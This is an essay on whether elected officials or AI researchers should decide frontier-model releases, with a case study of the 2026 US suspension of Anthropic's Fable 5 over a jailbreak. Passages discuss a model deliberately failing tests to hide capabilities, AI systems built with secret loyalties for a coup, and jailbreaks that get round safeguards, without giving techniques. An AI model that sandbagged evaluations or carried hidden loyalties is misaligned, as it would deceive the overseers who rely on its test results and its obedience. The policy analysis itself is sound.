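Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. A model released in California could help a criminal attack a hospital in Kenya, whose patients can't vote in California or US federal elections. If bearing the risk gives people a claim to a say in the decision, Kenyans have that claim too.

In *After the Revolution?* (1970), Dahl stated the underlying principle that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have a right to participate in that government. This principle is very hard to apply. In "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that almost any decision might affect almost anyone, so a strict reading would give nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything. Other philosophers would limit the vote to people who have to obey a state's laws. That would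 exclude the Kenyan patients, who don't have to obey American law even though it lets a company expose them to danger.

Amodei's combination of democratic governments would represent more people than the United States alone, but still nobody in China. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises him for treating China as an existential threat and never mentioning the United Nations. Almost every country belongs to the UN, but many of those governments don't answer to their own citizens, so a government's seat may give its people no voice. In a 1999 essay, Dahl himself doubted that international organisations could be democratic, because they are so far removed from the citizens they affect.

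Alignment researchers could claim an advantage over politicians because they don't depend on votes. They are free to count a death in Kenya as heavily as one in California, while a senator who did so might lose her seat. But nothing obliges researchers to do this, and Kenyans couldn't remove them if they didn't.

The republican demand that people be able to contest power may be easier to meet across borders than a demand that they get a vote. The United States could warn foreign governments early about dangerous test results, let them object before a release, and allow injured foreigners to sue the developer in American courts. Kenya can also ban a model within its territory, but that wouldn't stop a criminal elsewhere from using it against a Kenyan hospital, or a company in California from using it to build the next model.

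## Can elected officials judge and act well enough?

Elected officials may have the best claim to make safety decisions and still make them badly. They could misread the evidence, or understand it and have political reasons to ignore it.

### What legislators know

Few members of the US Congress have a technical background. The Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025) lists ten engineers, two physicists, two chemists, a geologist and five software executives among the 541 members. Some may be counted more than once, because members can list several occupations. By contrast, 47% of senators and 31% of House members have practised law.

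Prospect (2026) recalls a 2018 hearing at which Senator Orrin Hatch asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook could make money from a free product, and Zuckerberg replied that it ran advertisements. People remember such moments because they are embarrassing, which makes them weak evidence about the average legislator. The magazine's comparison with the 2008 financial crisis is more useful. Few British MPs understood the derivatives that crashed the world economy, but regulators and the banks' own boards didn't understand them either.

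Legislators don't have to read test records themselves if their staff can. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes congressional staff who come to him knowing only that their boss "wants to do something on AI". Companies offer briefings to fill the gap. In 2025 Meta spent $26 million on lobbying, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI $6 million combined, though not all of this lobbying was about AI.

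Congress once had its own technical advisers. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees relied on testimony from the same scientists who had thought up a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to reduce this dependence, and the office produced about 750 reports and other documents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* cites a 1990 survey of congressional staff in which half called the office very useful and nobody said it was not useful.

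Congress stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. According to Physics Today, a new Republican majority wanted to show voters that it was serious about cutting waste. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress' Own 'Think Tank' Falls Victim to Cuts by GOP* (1995) reported that the closure saved $22 million a year and eliminated 200 jobs. Critics also said that the office duplicated other agencies' work, that some of its reports were biased, and that it was too slow for the pace of legislation. The complaint about speed matters for AI because a long study could help Congress write a law on frontier models, but could not help it decide whether a company may release one next week.

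The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has taken over part of the old office's work, and its technology unit has grown from 49 people in 2019 to more than 100. In October 2026 four Democrats and a Republican introduced a House bill to revive the old office. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* reports that the office would have to answer lawmakers' requests within 14 days and could appoint outside scientists for up to a year. These scientists would know current models well, but many would come from AI companies and hope to go back, so the bill calls for measures against conflicts of interest. FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* reports that the bill specifies no funding and that similar bills have failed before.

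### Choosing between experts who disagree

Officials with good staff would still hear conflicting advice. Suppose a company wants to let a new model run experiments unattended, and a minister asks two researchers whether this is safe. One says the model deliberately failed some tests to hide what it can do. The other has read the same transcripts and thinks the model made ordinary mistakes. The minister can't tell who is right by reading the transcripts herself.

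In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked whether a layperson in this position can have good reasons for trusting one expert more than the other, and examined five kinds of evidence the layperson might use.

The experts' arguments are one kind of evidence. The minister can't check most of the technical claims, but she can see whether one researcher answers every objection while the other keeps leaving them unanswered. Goldman thinks this is some evidence that the first researcher has greater expertise. A quick, smooth reply is much weaker evidence, because a coached witness can give one. The minister would do better to make the two researchers answer each other in writing than to watch them debate.

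The minister could also ask other experts, though their number matters less than whether they reached their opinions independently. Suppose she is 10% confident that the model is hiding something, which is odds of 1 to 9. The first researcher would report hiding 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it were not. A report of hiding from this researcher multiplies the odds by 80/20, or 4, to 4 to 9, which raises the minister's confidence to about 31%. The same report from a second, equally reliable researcher who worked independently would multiply the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 9, or 64%.

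But suppose the second researcher simply believes whatever the first one says. Goldman shows that the multiplier for the second opinion is then:

P(second agrees | first reports hiding, and it is real) ÷ P(second agrees | first reports hiding, and it is not real)

The follower agrees whether the first researcher is right or wrong, so both probabilities are 1, the multiplier is 1, and the minister should stay at 31%. The result is the same if the follower agrees only 40% of the time, as long as that rate doesn't depend on whether the first researcher is right. The second opinion adds evidence if the second researcher checked the reasoning and would have objected to a mistake. A hundred researchers who sign a letter after reading the same METR report may therefore give the minister less evidence than one other team that has examined the transcripts.

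In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. One reason to doubt Goldman's argument is that a follower may have chosen carefully whom to follow, and that choice is some evidence that the leader is reliable.

The minister could also judge researchers by their credentials and by other experts' assessments. Alignment research has no equivalent of a medical licence, so the minister would have to rely on degrees, past employers and reputation. Goldman points out that credentials also rest on agreement among experts. If a whole field shares a mistake, its members will give good references to people who make the same mistake.

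Conflicts of interest are easier for a layperson to check. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded reports reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The minister can ask whether either researcher owns shares in the company. She would find it harder to detect a bias shared by the whole field, such as a tendency to attract people who were already worried about AI.

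Goldman thinks an expert's past performance may be the best evidence of whether to trust them. Only specialists can predict the time of a solar eclipse, but anyone can see on the day whether they were right. AI testers make some predictions that laypeople can check in the same way, such as whether hired attackers will get past a safeguard within a week. A juror has no time to investigate an expert witness's record, but a government that consults the same testers every few months could track how often their predictions are right.

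The minister could also ask the two researchers to agree on a new test that gives the model a reason to do well. Its score might jump if it had been hiding its abilities, but should barely change if it had made ordinary mistakes. Both researchers would write down their predictions beforehand, so the minister could read the result without understanding how the model works. This would not help her estimate the chance of a catastrophe, because nobody has a record of predicting one.

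Goldman calls his conclusion "decidedly mixed". Even his simpler tests take some skill, because someone has to notice when a fluent reply doesn't answer the objection. The minister needs technical staff for this, though fewer than she would need to repeat the company's evaluation. A chief executive with no background in alignment has the same problem, and usually has a financial stake in the answer.

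### Elections, money and fear of China

Officials who know whom to believe may still fail to act. US House members face voters every two years and senators every six, which could tempt them to ignore dangers that will appear after the next election, though this is less of a worry for AI because a model could do its damage well within a single term. Frequent changes of government are a bigger problem for the people who test models. The Biden administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in 2023, and the Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025, dropping "safety" and revising its mission. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who wants to make CAISI permanent by law, called it unhealthy for each administration to start a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*.

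Two political groups with AI money tried to influence the 2026 congressional elections. The fundraising figures below come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, published in September, and the figures for spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
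|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Donors include | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic, which gave half the money |
| Raised | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Winners among candidates it backed | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known victory came in a Democratic primary in New York in June, when it spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the legislator behind the state's RAISE Act. Bores lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so the result doesn't show that money decided the race. But a legislator considering sponsoring a safety bill may well remember the $8 million spent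 against him. The victory also set Leading the Future back, because OpenAI employees objected and Brockman then withdrew from a planned second donation of $25 million.

Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* that both groups largely stopped supporting candidates directly in the general election. By then the public had turned against the industry. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado, won House seats with Public First's help.

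Money may have more influence after the election, when fewer people are watching. A bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a presidential veto, and it usually needs 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, so blocking a safety law is much easier than passing one. Donations on the other side create obligations too, and a legislator whom Public First helped to elect may be slow to support a rule that Anthropic dislikes. *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a federal budget package that allowed up to $10 million for CAISI. The two groups spent more than eleven times that amount on the elections.

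The US administration's main argument against slowing AI development is that other countries would continue. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, rejected a pause in a television interview on 30 September, days before President Trump chose him to lead the new Super Intelligence Force. Asianet Newsable reports that he called superintelligence a national security issue and said it would be unwise for the United States to back away while others developed it. He also said the government had promoted both aviation and its safety, and would do the same for AI. Trump said the new group's task was to make sure America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence".

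If China really would build the same system a month later, an American delay might achieve little, and officials are entitled to weigh that. But a government can also try to change what China does, so the administration's opposition to international rules is hard to reconcile with its argument. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in January that "we continue to push back against global AI governance" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2026). The administration also agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. By May it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The administration may have wanted to keep Chinese companies dependent on American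 chips. Even so, helping a rival get more compute fits poorly with refusing to slow down for fear of that rival. Company executives use the race as a reason too, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to stop training.

Fear of blame can push an official toward approving a model or toward blocking it. If she approves a model and criminals use it to shut down a hospital, the victims can be identified and the decision can be traced to her. If she blocks a model that would have protected the hospital, the patients may never learn that it could have helped them. For harms of this size, fear of blame probably makes officials too cautious.

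The incentives may reverse for a rare disaster. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing one. If an elected official delays it, the company's investors and customers complain immediately. If she approves it, then 99 times out of 100 nothing terrible happens and she looks sensible. If the disaster does happen, the most she can lose is her office, whether a thousand people die or a million. The 2026 elections are only indirect evidence of how voters would assign blame for a catastrophe, since no candidate had to answer for one. A chief executive's losses are also limited, so moving the decision to a company would not solve this problem.

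### Using AI to stay in power

Some officials might use AI to stop voters from ever removing them. Forethought's paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI that is more broadly capable than people to seize power in an established democracy.

A president who wants to stay in office illegally currently needs soldiers and civil servants to carry out his orders, and they may refuse. The paper argues that a leader could replace them with AI systems loyal only to him. The leader of an AI project could also build secret loyalties into its systems. Military robots, for example, could pass every security test and later obey him instead of their commanders. Or a few people could have exclusive access to a system far better than human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking. Wiblin's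 *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (2025), an interview about the research, also discusses the danger of "autocratisation", in which elected leaders use AI to dismantle checks and balances in a way that might never look like a coup.

No one has staged such a coup, and the argument depends on AI becoming much more capable and on armed forces and government departments adopting it widely. But the argument is already relevant to release decisions. If a government bars a model from public release on safety grounds while its own agencies keep using it, officials gain the kind of exclusive access that the paper warns about, even if the safety concerns are sincere.

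Davidson and colleagues propose that AI projects make and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share access to frontier models among several parties. They also propose that governments adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a secret loyalty in one supplier's AI could not compromise all of those systems.

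These measures have drawbacks. Sharing a model that is very good at hacking makes a coup harder but gives more people a chance to misuse it. Audits are limited because researchers have no reliable way to rule out secret loyalties or other hidden goals. Elected officials therefore need alignment researchers even to protect democracy from other officials. Some US policy has also moved away from restraint. In June 2026 Trump replaced a Biden-era directive centred on civil rights and privacy with one telling military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The change doesn't show that anyone intends to misuse AI, but it increases the need for clear principles on government use.

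Company leaders could also use AI to stage a coup. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the research, names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to do so. A chief executive has no army, but he can use a model before anyone outside the company knows it exists, and his staff control its training. A few alignment researchers with enough access to that training could also secretly make the model loyal to them. The risk of a coup is therefore a reason to divide control over AI rather than move all of it from politicians to a laboratory.

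### What only governments can do

A legislature can bind every developer in its country, while an alignment researcher who persuades one company to stop a training run has no power over its competitors. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would prohibit superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place, according to Common Dreams. No company or group of researchers could impose such a rule, and a company that agreed to a voluntary pause would have to trust its rivals to keep to it.

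Governments can also force companies to disclose evidence. METR needed Anthropic's permission to study the company's research and had to accept its redactions. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published in June, would require the largest developers to undergo outside audits twice a year and report critical incidents to federal regulators. Violators could be fined up to $1 million a day. The richest companies could afford even the maximum of $365 million a year, but auditors with legal powers would no longer depend on being invited back. The draft would also override state laws on AI model development for three years, so it could weaken some rules while strengthening others. Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act, another bill she wrote with Obernolte, to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement.

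Only governments can make treaties, control exports and inspect one another's compliance, and these are the main ways to address the fear that other countries will continue AI development if one stops. Companies can ask for an international agreement, as Anthropic has, but they can't sign one. An unelected government could do all this too, but elected officials also have to face voters afterwards. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, and incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the administration's chip exports.

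Officials also often make decisions in fields where they lack technical training. As Thomas and Buckmaster observe in *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for the Australian parliament, policymakers regularly have to decide complex questions that involve serious public risks, and they rely on experts to do it. After the anthrax letters of 2001, members of Congress turned to a 1993 report from the Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress had closed in 1995. The report explained how biological weapons worked in plain language that legislators could use without being microbiologists. It estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax released over Washington could kill up to three million people in the right weather.

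Other governments have kept or built such expertise. Germany's parliament still has an equivalent office, which published a study of generative AI six months after ChatGPT came out. Britain exempted its AI Security Institute from normal civil service pay limits so it could compete for specialists. Transformer cites an estimate that an American office like the old one would now cost nearly $100 million a year, less than Leading the Future had raised by September. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that legislators are supposed to come from many backgrounds, and that Congress could hire the experts it lacks whenever it chose.

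## What happened when the US government took a release decision itself?

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two models that the company had released three days earlier. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and the public lost access for nearly three weeks. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reported that the government had never used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Appointed officials serving an elected president overruled Anthropic's executives, and many security specialists objected. The case is some of the best evidence of how a government makes such a decision when it has the power but no settled procedure.

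### A voluntary review

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, an instruction to federal agencies that needed no vote in Congress. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to prepare a system for reviewing frontier models.

The agencies were to develop classified tests of how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service, would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered". The agencies also had to design a voluntary arrangement in which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer would choose those partners together. The lobbying firm BGR (2026) notes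 that a rejected draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or government clearance for new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the arrangement voluntary in form, but pointed out that it created a good deal of machinery for reviewing models before release.

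The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the review could miss dangerous models if developers declined to take part, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if 30 days was too short. It also described a continuing shift in federal policy away from AI safety, including alignment, and towards security against attacks. That shift matters for automated research because a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at AI research might not be covered, and the order doesn't ask a company to wait before using a new model in-house.

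### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters that block dangerous requests, including many about hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

Before Fable's launch, Anthropic, the US government, UK AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat its safeguards, according to Anthropic. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company says only that Anthropic gave notice several times and the government did not object.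 If officials did approve Fable, they changed their minds within three days, but if they only didn't object, they may never have made a decision about it.

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning, Axios reports. Amazon's warning is more credible because the company is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its cloud computing, so it had something to lose by raising the alarm. Nolan found it unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative or because the White House asked.

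Accounts of the Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and mentioned a "national security threat" without explaining it. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

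Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the letter, reported that Anthropic would need a licence from the Commerce Department before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and would face civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed (*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, The Straits Times). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Americans could still use the models legally, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off.

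### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It had reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor, previously known software flaws, and said other public models could find them too. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks help with a wide range of attacks. Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet make a model impossible to jailbreak. It argued that new releases would almost stop if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak.

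David Sacks, who advises the president on AI, gave the administration's version on X the next day. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused, and that the government then "reluctantly" imposed the controls (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). He said Anthropic had once described Mythos as a cyberweapon, and he found it hard to see how a jailbreak that gave people the use of one could be minor. He also expressed surprise that the company had rejected a "reasonable safety request" (New Kerala, 2026). Another senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

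The two sides use different language, but both accept that Fable stayed online until the letter arrived and that Amodei told officials in several calls that the jailbreak was narrow. Without a record of those calls, outsiders can't tell whether he refused a reasonable request, because that depends on what officials had shown him and how long he had to respond.

Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one flaw, and all of the other models Anthropic tried, at least eight, could do the same.

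This comparison is good evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable that they couldn't have got elsewhere, although Anthropic ran it itself. It is weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could have got with the same method and more time. That seems to have been Sacks's worry, since only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the full abilities of Mythos.

The two sides also measured the danger against different baselines. Anthropic asked what the jailbreak let people do that they couldn't already do with other models on the market. Administration officials told Axios that those models posed no comparable threat because none was as capable as Mythos. If the officials were right, a minor flaw in Fable's safeguards could matter more than a major flaw in a weaker model's.

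On Sunday 14 June, security professionals wrote to Lutnick and the national cyber director asking them to lift the controls. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, led the group, according to SC Media. They described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws. They also argued that the ban had taken the best models away from the people who defend computer systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. SecurityWeek reports that more than 100 people had signed, from companies including Adobe and Nvidia, and that they also asked for an open and scientific way of assessing AI risks.

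The signatories had relevant expertise, since the dispute was about hacking. But many of them used such models at work, so the ban affected them directly, and people can sign a letter without examining the evidence. Anthropic also weakened one of their arguments when it wrote on 30 June that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, had read Amazon's report. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained, and that the model had done what defenders need it to do. Her opinion deserves more weight than a signature, though Anthropic had sent her the report.

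A few more days of testing could have settled much of this, but not whether the public should have access to the model in the meantime. Anthropic would have kept it available, while the government wanted it taken offline.

### Expertise and written evidence

The Commerce Department, which issued the order, also houses CAISI, whose staff could have done that testing. Press accounts of the Thursday and Friday mention Lutnick, the treasury secretary Scott Bessent and unnamed White House officials, but no CAISI tester. CAISI may have advised these officials privately.

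Anthropic says that CAISI researchers later tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reports their opinion fairly, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that its leaders had treated as inadequate. However, very strong safeguards can still have one serious weakness.

Amazon had put its findings in a report, but Anthropic says that the government gave it only verbal evidence and that it had to work out for itself which report had prompted the order. The news agencies that saw Lutnick's letter describe it differently. Bloomberg reported that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters reported that he warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models. Both descriptions could be accurate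 if he named a danger without giving evidence for it.

Officials may have had other reasons. Nolan cites a Semafor report that the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, though Semafor couldn't establish what the suspicion was based on. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

The government has not published the directive or the evidence behind it. Officials may have had intelligence that someone was exploiting Fable, or may have seen a broader jailbreak than the one Anthropic reviewed. In either case, the suspension could have been sensible, and its critics were judging it on incomplete evidence. If officials had only Amazon's report, they probably overreacted. It is also unclear whether they considered a milder step, such as making Anthropic block all hacking-related requests for a week.

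The secrecy also made it hard for officials to show that they had acted in good faith. The administration was already in a bitter dispute with Anthropic over military contracts. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration on AI policy, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the order was legal warfare against one company or extreme hawkishness. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the dispute. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, worried that AI companies would become less open with the government. That would seriously weaken government testing, which relies heavily on what companies choose to show.

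### Export law and the lack of an appeal

Export controls let the government require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. They also cover "deemed exports", in which someone gives such technology to a foreigner inside the country. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of these powers on a particular frontier model for national security reasons.

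The law was a poor fit for the danger because a jailbreak works for anyone who learns it, but the order applied only to foreigners. If Anthropic had been able to check its users' nationality, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while a Canadian nurse could not. The order worked as a general recall only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreigners.

The order also did little about automated research. Anthropic's foreign employees lost the right to use the models, which must have disrupted the company's work, but American employees could still use them to build the next model. A government worried mainly about runaway AI research would have needed the power to restrict that use.

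Lutnick was demanding a licence ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing. The demand and the order are legally compatible because the disclaimer covers only the order's own section on frontier models, and another clause preserves the existing powers of federal departments. A developer that relied on the disclaimer would still have misjudged what the government could do.

Lutnick's letter explained how Anthropic could apply for a licence, but the application would have gone to the department that had imposed the ban. US law also exempts most export control decisions from the usual rules for court review of agency decisions. Anthropic negotiated instead, and its technical staff travelled to Washington over the weekend and met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. A company valued at more than $900 billion can get such meetings, but a small developer might have had to wait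 for a reply to its application.

The company's customers had even less say. Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable when it became unavailable. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Britain and France are American allies, but the ban covered their citizens as fully as China's, and those citizens could not vote against the government that imposed it.

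Anthropic did not object to government control in principle. In its statement of 12 June it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent and fair process set out in a statute and based on technical facts. (Several proposals for such a process exist.)

### What changed before Fable came back

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, that enough safeguards were in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). This order makes sense if the government was worried about who had access, since it could approve a short list of organisations but not millions of users. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the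 next day.

The main technical change was a new filter. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Some users soon complained that Fable had become worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, whose founder sits on Amazon's board.

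That is a modest result for such a drastic step. If the jailbreak was minor, the public lost access to the model for nearly three weeks and got only a slightly stricter filter in return. If it was serious, blocking one technique seems a weak reason to restore access, because Anthropic itself expects people to find more jailbreaks. The government may have learnt something reassuring about Fable in those weeks, but it has not published any such finding.

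Anthropic also made promises that went well beyond the jailbreak. It would give the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so officials could test both before a broad release. It would quickly report significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. Fortune (2026) took the announcement as a sign that Anthropic wanted to settle security concerns in advance and avoid another delay. Lutnick, in a post quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, although the US had no licensing system for model releases.

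The most useful product of the dispute may be a common scale for jailbreaks, which Anthropic is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on four criteria:

- how much it adds to what an attacker could do with existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little work it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

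Such a scale would have helped in June. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first two criteria, and officials who disagreed could have said which score was wrong and why. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms how serious they are. But it has not said what score would make it withdraw a model, so its proposal leaves open the question that divided Amodei and the administration.

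### The Pentagon's dispute over use

The government wanted fewer restrictions on Anthropic's models in the dispute that had soured relations. The Pentagon had sought contract terms to let it use them for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused because it would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", which barred the Defense Department and its partners from using Anthropic's products.

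An elected government has a strong claim to decide how its armed forces operate within the law, and voters never chose Anthropic to set limits on them. But Anthropic was declining to sell a product for certain purposes, as suppliers generally may, and the Pentagon could have bought another company's model. The Pentagon used a label meant for security threats, which also put pressure on businesses outside the dispute.

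This time Anthropic could challenge the decision in court, and it sued in federal court in northern California in March. Geo News reported at the start of July that a US judge had thrown out the Pentagon's directive, though the lawsuit was still going on. Even so, the Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products and had removed them from Maven, a military software system supplied by Palantir.

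Anyone who favors giving safety decisions to elected officials has to account for both episodes. Within five months, the same administration punished a company for keeping restrictions on its model and then for not having strong enough ones. The two positions are compatible, since a government may want to have a powerful tool and keep it from others. But that aim differs from making AI safe for everyone, and alignment researchers would not necessarily share it.

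### Licensing without a licence?

The agencies finished the review framework required by Trump's order in August but did not publish it. Conner (2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. He wrote that, as of 13 October, outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who had access to the text, or whether a company in the scheme could still share its models with foreign governments. The last question matters to UK AISI, which had helped test Fable.

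The charge of licensing in disguise goes back to June, when an administration official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. Someone familiar with the matter predicted that companies would no longer dare to defy the White House. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models in July only after a preview the government required, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

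A developer may still legally refuse a review and release its model. But it would know that the Commerce Department can send a letter on a Friday afternoon and that customers may lose access the same night. That threat is probably enough to make a company accept a review if it is about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was. Conner's label therefore seems fair for the largest American developers, though it is less clear that the framework binds smaller developers or those whose models fall below the secret threshold.

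Requiring what amounts to a licence may be a good idea. Drug companies and airlines need permission too, and reviewing each powerful model before release might prevent a disaster. But a normal licensing system has published criteria, written reasons and a way to appeal. This one puts similar pressure on companies without showing them or the public that the government applies the same standard to everyone. Trump's order also states that it creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

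On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general.) The companies committed to policing themselves, and Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so a company could break it without a legal penalty, and a company that fully complied could still receive a letter like Lutnick's.

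Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials to coordinate federal policy on AI. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026), the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should do about them, so the report is due around 1 February 2027. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) adds that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, and will also examine how the government learns of AI-related break-ins and other incidents.

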